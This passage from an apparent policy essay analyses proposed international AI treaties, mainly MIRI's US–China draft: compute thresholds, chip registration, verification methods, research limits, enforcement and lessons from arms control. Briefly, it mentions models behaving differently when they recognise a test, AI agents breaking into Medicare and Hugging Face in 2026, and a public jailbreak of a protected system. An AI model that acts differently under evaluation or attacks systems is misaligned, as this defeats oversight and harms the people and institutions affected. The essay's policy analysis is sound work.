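Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model that summarises legal documents. It would give the technical body its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would visit the data centre, check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and sign an approval. Either could refuse. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. A well-funded university laboratory could reach the 10^22 FLOP level in about a week, so the inspectors would have to deal with academics as well as large companies.

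The treaty would also cover chips, measured against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and put it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners of large data centres would keep their chips where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a larger centre and use them remotely. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

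An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold alone, but only for 30 days. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to it but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

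Only treaty members could make AI chips or own monitored clusters, and non-members would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines. That would give other countries a reason to join, though they would have no vote on the council that set the rules. Other countries would eventually have to join for the treaty to keep working. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

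They acknowledge that neither government wants such a treaty yet, so MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The two countries would then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage if it opens.

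### Licensing as a looser alternative

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling or checking AI development. Two of them, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27, a limit one thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's. An authority would approve each large run before it began, and the chips would have a built-in way to shut them down.

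A model the size of GPT-5 would be legal under such a system if its developer met the conditions. Far fewer projects would need inspectors, and governments would give up much less. But regulators would have to judge whether a model was safe enough to train, and Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to do that. Their objection is convincing for loss of control, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It is less convincing for misuse, because testers can measure whether a model helps people hack and can require better safeguards before its release.

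The choice between licensing and a ban has a limited effect on what verification would require. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that governments would need largely the same equipment and inspectors to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

### Why the proposals focus on chips

The proposals rely on the same bottleneck as export controls. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies make the special memory the chips need.

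The size of a training run determines how many chips it takes. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated maximum. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip uses 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, together they draw about 45 MW, which is more than 30,000 average American homes use. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes.

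| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Rules that start at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4.5 kW | MIRI draft: approval |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | MIRI draft: ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Both licensing plans: licence; EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | California's SB 53: duties for frontier developers |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | Both licensing plans: ban |

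A developer with fewer chips can train for longer. At this rate, 16 chips would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and estimate two years, which they think is long enough to make such a run impractical.

But training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need only 320 in about four years. Less than three years later, it would need only 16, which nobody would have to declare. Governments can therefore control AI through chips only for a limited time unless they also slow improvements in training methods.

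### Which checks are ready

| Means of checking | What it can reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and sales records | Who owns the chips | Usable now, with gaps for chips already sold |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Usable now for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Usable now, but intrusive |
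| Devices in or beside the chips | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Mostly research |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Whether the developer described it truthfully | Mostly research |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects | Usable now, with no guarantee of success |

Koopmanschap and Barten divide these tasks into three. Inspectors must check that monitored chips are used within the rules, track new chips from the factory into monitored data centres, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain possible even if the limit on compute becomes low, because inspectors would know where the monitored chips were and few factories can make new ones. Inspectors are most likely to fail at finding undeclared chips.

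### Finding undeclared chips

Public records already account for most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to a company. Another 1.1 million are in China with no identified owner, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners have no reason to hide them, but one in 3,000 of these missing chips would be enough to train a model at the MIRI draft's limit in 90 days. Governments could reduce the number of missing chips by making sellers hand over their records, and a treaty would let governments compare their findings.

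Satellite images can help identify large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones, which look much like other commercial buildings. This threshold comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller ones. Electricity records can also make data centres hard to distinguish from factories and cryptocurrency miners, which use a lot of power day and night too.

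Satellites could do much to enforce the limit of 10^27 FLOP in the two licensing plans, but very little to enforce the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft. At the rate assumed above, a 10,000-chip site, about the smallest that satellites could find, would need almost eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. It could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and a 320-chip site could do the same in three months on less than half a megawatt.

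Deliberate hiding makes compliance harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Two of the eight proposals they compared, Aguirre's licensing plan and a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues to pause above 10^25 FLOP, include no measures for finding hidden sites.

The main reply to this objection is that secret projects need people, who may reveal them. A large hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, engineers and someone to buy the chips. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, and a small AI project would need far fewer people. Chip inventories, satellites and informants together could make a large secret project very risky for the state running it, though none of them can show that a small one doesn't exist.

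### Checking what declared chips are doing

Under the MIRI draft, a data centre could keep running existing models (inference) but could not train a large new one. The same chips can do both, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

Inspectors might use several technical methods to check compliance. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during large training runs, so inspectors could measure that traffic or limit the connections between chips. The chips could keep a protected record of their work. A developer could hand over a log of a training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same result.

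Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing on-chip devices that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. They knew of no significant progress since. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. A treaty signed now would therefore need inspectors with constant physical access to the chips. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown is easy to verify, but the owner would lose all the income from those chips.

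*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is often called the "six layers" study. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been through serious attempts to break them.

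If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation (an invented figure), together they would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6). But the three technical layers work only on chips that inspectors can reach. At a secret site, only the three that depend on people would remain, and the chance would fall to 66%. It would fall further if the secrecy rules that silenced whistleblowers also made interviews ineffective.

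### Checking research

A limit on compute alone would weaken as methods improved, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. Members would ban or closely supervise work on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many places. Research on narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

Restrictions on AI research would be much harder to check than limits on data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wanted to advance frontier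 AI would eventually need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight are for finding secret projects. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, search warrants approved by an international judge, and sting operations in which an official pretends to recruit for an illegal project. A model for the rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The catalogue also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening people.

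Twelve mechanisms apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, and several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned work was under way. An AI program could read a company's code and report only possible violations. Five more mechanisms check what monitored chips are doing, and the last three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

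Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to find secret projects, and automatic review the best way to monitor declared ones. He also values a rule that all large training runs on monitored chips use only known methods, because a state that discovers something in a secret laboratory then couldn't apply it in its biggest data centres without revealing it.

The small number of experts helps too. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and most would obey a law backed by prison sentences. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Nobody has tested whether progress would slow in the same proportion, but if it did, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take at least 40 years instead of four. This estimate would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves, since the threat of prison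 has no effect on software, which is also easier to hide than a scientist.

These measures could harm people who have broken no rule. A government that reads researchers' messages and questions them about their work could use the same powers against its critics, and Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. The risk is small for a whistleblower line but large for software that monitors every researcher's computer. Such software would be a poor fit for a country without independent courts, such as China, which would have to be one of the first members.

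### How long limits on chips could work

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could recover from each. He considers five almost impossible to reverse. Two are the discovery of more efficient training methods and of entirely new approaches to AI, which nobody can unlearn. The other three involve dangerous models that developers have built, released or allowed to operate on their own.

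A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. Even an honest developer couldn't prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate the research leading to one. Once such a model exists, they would have to monitor small clusters all over the world.

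How much time treaty members have depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the higher rate, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need 320 in less than 14 months, and a treaty might be out of date before its members had finished registering their chips.

The MIRI draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running. The agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face in 2026 did far less damage than the catastrophes Barnett has in mind, but the break-ins show that a limit on future training would not prevent some harms from existing models.

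Barnett recommends steps that would keep a limit possible without imposing one. Governments could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, fund research on monitoring, and keep chipmaking equipment in few countries. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps cost much less than a ban, and some would help enforce ordinary laws. But the last two conflict with the request Barbados and other countries made in Bridgetown for their own computing infrastructure.

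He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would have applied equally well five years ago and will apply in five years' time. It is a good argument for a chip register, because governments would lose little by setting one up too soon, but a weaker argument for a ban lasting decades.

### Letting rivals into the data centre

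American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would examine an American company's training code and data before a run, and American inspectors would do the same in China. Inspectors could remember the techniques they saw and report them to their governments, and even one clever technique could be more useful than years of spying.

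The draft has several protections for sensitive material. Inspectors would read it at the facility, the owner would log what they looked at, and they could not remove any storage device. An automatic reviewer could also check the material and report only the answers to the treaty's questions, like the "blinded" instruments that chemical inspectors use. A ban would also make stolen methods less valuable, because nobody could legally use them for a large new model, though they would still be valuable to a state preparing to leave the treaty.

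Military data centres are a bigger obstacle, since neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors watch computers that process intelligence. Barnett suggests satellite images, power data and records of chip deliveries as partial substitutes for inspection. If those failed, each side would have to accept that the other had some unmonitored chips. A limit of 10^27 FLOP could still work if a few thousand chips went unmonitored, but a limit of 10^24 could not.

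### When the limits would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits when researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can control misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project exists. These conditions are all matters of judgement. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely, and the other could escape them only by leaving the treaty.

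Finke proposes a five-year limit. At the start, members would create an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. The plan starts with research, as the Vienna Convention on ozone did, but its restrictions would also apply from the beginning.

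Good conditions for relaxing a treaty's limits are hard to write because companies would work to satisfy the wording. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been enough to satisfy a treaty's conditions, the limits would have been relaxed on the basis of a safeguard that didn't hold.

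A limit on compute alone would also weaken over five years. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of 243 in that time, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the end would match one trained with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. That is more than three times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. Finke accepts that a compute limit slows development without stopping it. That may be enough for governments that want time to prepare, but not for those that share MIRI's fears.

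The plans also differ on how much notice a member must give before leaving. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members should be able to respond if a non-party starts to catch up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, during which the other members could make sure the departing state didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A powerful state is unlikely to accept a year of having its chips dismantled, so the longer period would mostly serve as a warning to everyone else, as Japan's two years' notice under the Washington Naval Treaty did in the 1930s.

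### What would happen to a violator

A member accused of cheating would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort or in an emergency, the draft would allow cyber or military attacks on the facility doing the dangerous work. The attackers would have to explain the attack publicly, limit harm to others and stop once that work stopped.

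If the United States accused China of breaking the treaty, or China accused the United States, the accused could block any finding by the UN Security Council with the same veto that Bernard Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. Each country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and threats, which comes close to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

Other members would also have little time to respond, because a state that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues considered having members destroy their chips and chip factories, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

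MIRI answers that governments frightened of superintelligence might attack a rival's project even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give them other options to try first. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, compares it to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison holds only as long as both sides fear the technology more than they fear each other. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would also be worried enough to enforce the rules. That may be true of the leaders who sign, but their successors could think differently, as later American leaders did about the ABM Treaty.

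Withholding chips and imposing sanctions might be enough against a small country outside the treaty. A threat by the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres might not be believable, because doing so could start a nuclear war. Finke mentions an alternative to bombing, in which members would hold digital keys to one another's AI chips and could stop the chips by refusing to renew a key. This would require chips that don't exist yet, and each country would have to trust its rival never to switch off its hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute.

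## What made cooperation work and how AI differs

The table compares the four historical cases and the three AI cases. The bans on biological and chemical weapons share a row.

| Case | Key actors | Visibility of the activity | Commercial value | Inspection | Penalty for staying out | Triggering crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation, 1970 | Two superpowers, about 30 possible bomb-makers | Good at declared plants, poor elsewhere | Moderate | Yes | Harder to buy nuclear technology | None immediate | Nine nuclear states; weak enforcement |
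| US–Soviet agreements, 1963–2010 | Two | High for silos, low for warheads | None | Satellites, later also inspectors | A continuing arms race | Cuba, 1962, for the hotline | Warning measures survive; the last limits expired in 2026 |
| Biological ban, 1972; chemical ban, 1993 | Two superpowers, then a few other armies | Low for germs, moderate for chemicals | High | None for germs, yes for chemicals | Trade limits, for chemicals only | None for germs; Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s for chemicals | Secret Soviet germ programme; declared chemical stocks destroyed |
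| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few producing countries and companies | High, from air samples | Moderate | None on site | Trade ban | Ozone hole, 1985 | Nearly complete phase-out |
| AI summits and UN bodies, since 2023 | Dozens of states, a few companies | Low | Very high | Voluntary tests | None | None at first | Shared evidence, no limits |
| US–China AI talks, since 2024 | Two | Low | Very high | None | None | Partly the agent break-ins of 2026 | An incident channel, not known to be working |
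| Draft AI treaties | Two at first | High for large data centres, low for small ones | Very high | Very intrusive | Loss of chips | None yet | Not adopted |

Seven cases can't show which column matters most, because favourable conditions tend to occur together. The ozone treaty had a trade ban, but it also covered chemicals that anyone could measure in the air, and companies were expecting to sell the substitutes. A larger sample of treaties helps, though it has its own weaknesses.

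### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined studies of treaties as medical researchers combine drug trials. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 gave enough detail for a joint statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The studies measured different things, such as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how far a result is from zero compared with its margin of error.

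Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In these five areas, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer than about five countries had negotiated them.

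These results are discouraging for most of what governments have done about AI since 2023, which has involved large meetings and voluntary reports but no penalties. They are more encouraging for MIRI's draft treaty, which would start with two countries and punish violations.

But the review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the hotline, SALT, the INF Treaty and START, and it would leave out a treaty between Washington and Beijing. Its 53 treaties are spread over six areas, an average of fewer than nine each, so the result for security rests on a small and unusual selection. A treaty that prevented one war in 50 years might also have no measurable effect in such data. Fuhrmann and Lupu did find an effect when they studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty separately.

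The finding on enforcement may also not show cause and effect, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The same doubt applies to the review's strangest result, which links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit, knowing that little would happen if they violated it.

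Still, the case of North Korea, where detection worked and enforcement didn't, fits the view that penalties matter. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. That seems too harsh for an incident channel, which takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to give up an advantage. But it is a serious warning for any agreement to limit training.

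### Why states refuse the inspections they need

Rivals in an arms race often spend heavily and end up with the same balance of power they started with. They could save the money by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much else. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

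In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*. Success would bring a gain of *G*. The deal creates a benefit *S* that the first state loses if the other finds out, which happens if the arming succeeds or if monitors notice an unsuccessful attempt, with probability *t*. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state keeps the deal if

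[*λ* + *t*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. If *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *G* is 40, monitors need at least a 62.5% chance of noticing the cheating. If *G*, the gain from cheating, were 30, a 37.5% chance would be enough.

There is also a limit on how much a state can safely reveal. Beyond it, the other side would do better to use what it had learned than to keep the deal. If that limit corresponds to a 50% chance of detection, the two states can reach a deal when the gain from cheating is 30 but not when it is 40, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however large the gain from cheating.

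This problem contributed to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though it hoped to resume later. It still kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

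Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the dockyard.

The three settings Coe and Vaynman studied (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) include arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose these settings themselves, and governments sometimes use secrecy as an excuse. The theory also assumes that states will act when they catch another state cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the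 negotiations. If that is right, better inspections alone would deter very little cheating.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that verification methods matter only once both sides are willing to make a deal. That is true, but the methods can also affect how willing they are. In the INF talks, a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one made inspections easier to accept.

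### Telling peaceful use from military use

Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so that label alone is little help in judging whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also consider how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

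| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Limits that need little or no inspection (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Close inspections that states can tolerate (nuclear plants) | A "dead zone" with almost no working agreements (cyber weapons, drones) |

An enrichment plant can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, but inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they also wanted Moscow to see that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

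Satellites moved into the dead zone as they improved. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to prove it. By 1984 it was also arguing that inspections would reveal too much about its other uses of space, and all the talks failed.

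The two theories differ over why the superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed too. Military missiles had moved into silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so photographs could distinguish them. Both changes probably helped, since sharper photographs are of limited use if the two kinds of rocket look the same.

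Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies. They divided some of these into periods as the technology changed, which gave 29 episodes. Only two were in the most favourable group, and sorting the rest took judgement. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so applying their theory to AI chips goes beyond the cases they tested.

### Chips, training runs, weights and agents

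Chips are easy to count, but it is hard to tell what they are used for. A limit on the number of chips avoids that problem, as the naval treaties did by limiting battleships regardless of their mission. Counting still reveals how much compute a country has and where it is, which matters if rivals are threatening to sabotage data centres. This trade-off between verification and security is fairly mild for commercial sites and severe for military ones.

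States can also limit the size of training runs, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess what a model is for. But to check what a run involved, inspectors might need to see the developer's code and data. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its model weights and training processes. The missile sensor and the chemical inspectors' "blinded" software both suggest a solution. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that the most useful inspections will be the hardest to accept until engineers can build an equivalent for training runs that both sides trust.

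*Model weights* are harder still. A company and an army could use the same file, and anyone who can read the whole file can copy it. Hidden copies are so easy to keep that Coe and Vaynman's assumption that inspectors with unlimited access would eventually be certain to detect cheating fails here. Governments could still agree on security standards for weights.

*Deployed agents* resemble cyber weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe put in the dead zone. Defensive and offensive uses look alike, and an agent's records may contain customers' data or military plans. An agreement could restrict what agents do instead of who has them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach. It banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, which other countries could see, but did not ban possessing them. States could agree to keep their agents out of hospital and nuclear command systems. A victim can often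 detect a break-in without inspecting anyone, though it may not know who was responsible.

The theories therefore favour limits on large clusters and rules about conduct over controls on finished models.

### Whether agreement needs a disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis. In normal times, the United States and China put national advantage first, and other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrain it. A crisis can make delay worse for states than agreement. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, states agreed on binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tension had blocked. After the banking crisis of 2007–08, they created the Financial Stability Board and tightened the rules on how much capital banks must hold.

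Other crises led to less cooperation. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but few international rules followed. COVID-19 killed millions but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer alike, people trust the experts in that field, and an institution already exists to do the work.

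The dates in the table support part of this argument. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis by eight months, and the Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole by a little over two years. But the crisis was a near miss and the ozone hole was detected through measurement, so neither was a disaster that had already killed large numbers of people.

Several agreements came without even that much of a shock. Britain and the United States pushed for the ban on biological weapons after deciding that such weapons were of little use to them. The 1972 missile limits followed years of negotiation and better satellites. A change of leader can also make a deal possible, as Gorbachev's rise did for the INF Treaty. Jane Vaynman's new book argues that domestic upheaval can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

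A disaster is not enough to produce cooperation either. Hiroshima showed the danger of atomic weapons about as clearly as any event could, yet the plan to put atomic energy under international control was deadlocked by the end of 1946. After the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, governments argued about the cause for more than a decade. That is consistent with the condition that the problem be undeniable, which neither Sverdlovsk nor COVID-19 met.

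Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases that began with a crisis, so their evidence can't show how often states agree without one. There is also nearly always a recent scare that could count as the trigger. For example, the United States and China announced their incident channel two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, but they had agreed to hold a dialogue two months before the attack.

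Most AI accidents would fit the four conditions poorly. If an American laboratory's AI agent damaged Chinese hospitals, the accident would hurt China and embarrass the United States. A virus designed with AI might spread everywhere, but governments could argue about its origin, as they did with COVID-19. A failure that hit banks in every large economy would come closest to meeting the conditions, because the harm would be shared and financial regulators already work together. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the crisis is a loss of control over AI that nobody can reverse.

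In the more useful part of the Chatham House argument, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements in advance, with parts they can add or remove to suit the emergency. American officials had a full draft of the HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol years before members adopted it in Kigali. Preparation also affects who benefits. Poorer countries had little say over the financial rules written after 2008, and the same could happen with AI.

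### Where AI is harder and where it is easier

AI is harder to control than the technologies in the earlier cases in four main ways:

- A finished model is even easier to copy than germs, which take a laboratory and some skill to grow.
- Developers move faster than earlier weapons builders did. A battleship took years to build, which gave rivals time to notice and respond. A large training run can take a few months or less, and its owner can start using the model soon afterwards.
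- Private companies have most of the money and information. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. The ozone and chemical treaties also regulated private companies, but governments could test a gas or a chemical in their own laboratories. With AI they often need the developer's permission.
- Nobody has an agreed measure of danger. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors can miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. The researchers note that false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could keep its promise and still face punishment. Inspectors who disagreed about whether a model was dangerous would raise many false alarms.

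Negotiators on AI have an advantage that earlier negotiators did not, because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all new AI chips. Many countries mine uranium, and factories all over the world make chlorine. As long as chip production stays this concentrated, governments could track new AI chips with less effort than the IAEA needs to track nuclear material.

There are also few leading developers, and nearly all of them are in two countries. That fits the treaty review's finding about small groups, though two rivals are very different from a few friendly trading partners.

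The last advantage is that neither government wants an AI that escapes its control. In the Cold War both sides feared accidents, but each still saw a bigger arsenal as useful. A state that secretly builds a more powerful AI may be among its first victims. In the earlier numerical example, monitors needed a 62.5% chance of catching a cheat who stood to gain 40. If fear of losing control halved that gain, they would need only a 12.5% chance, which inspectors might achieve without seeing the most sensitive secrets. But leaders who trusted their engineers to control the AI would still expect to gain the full 40.
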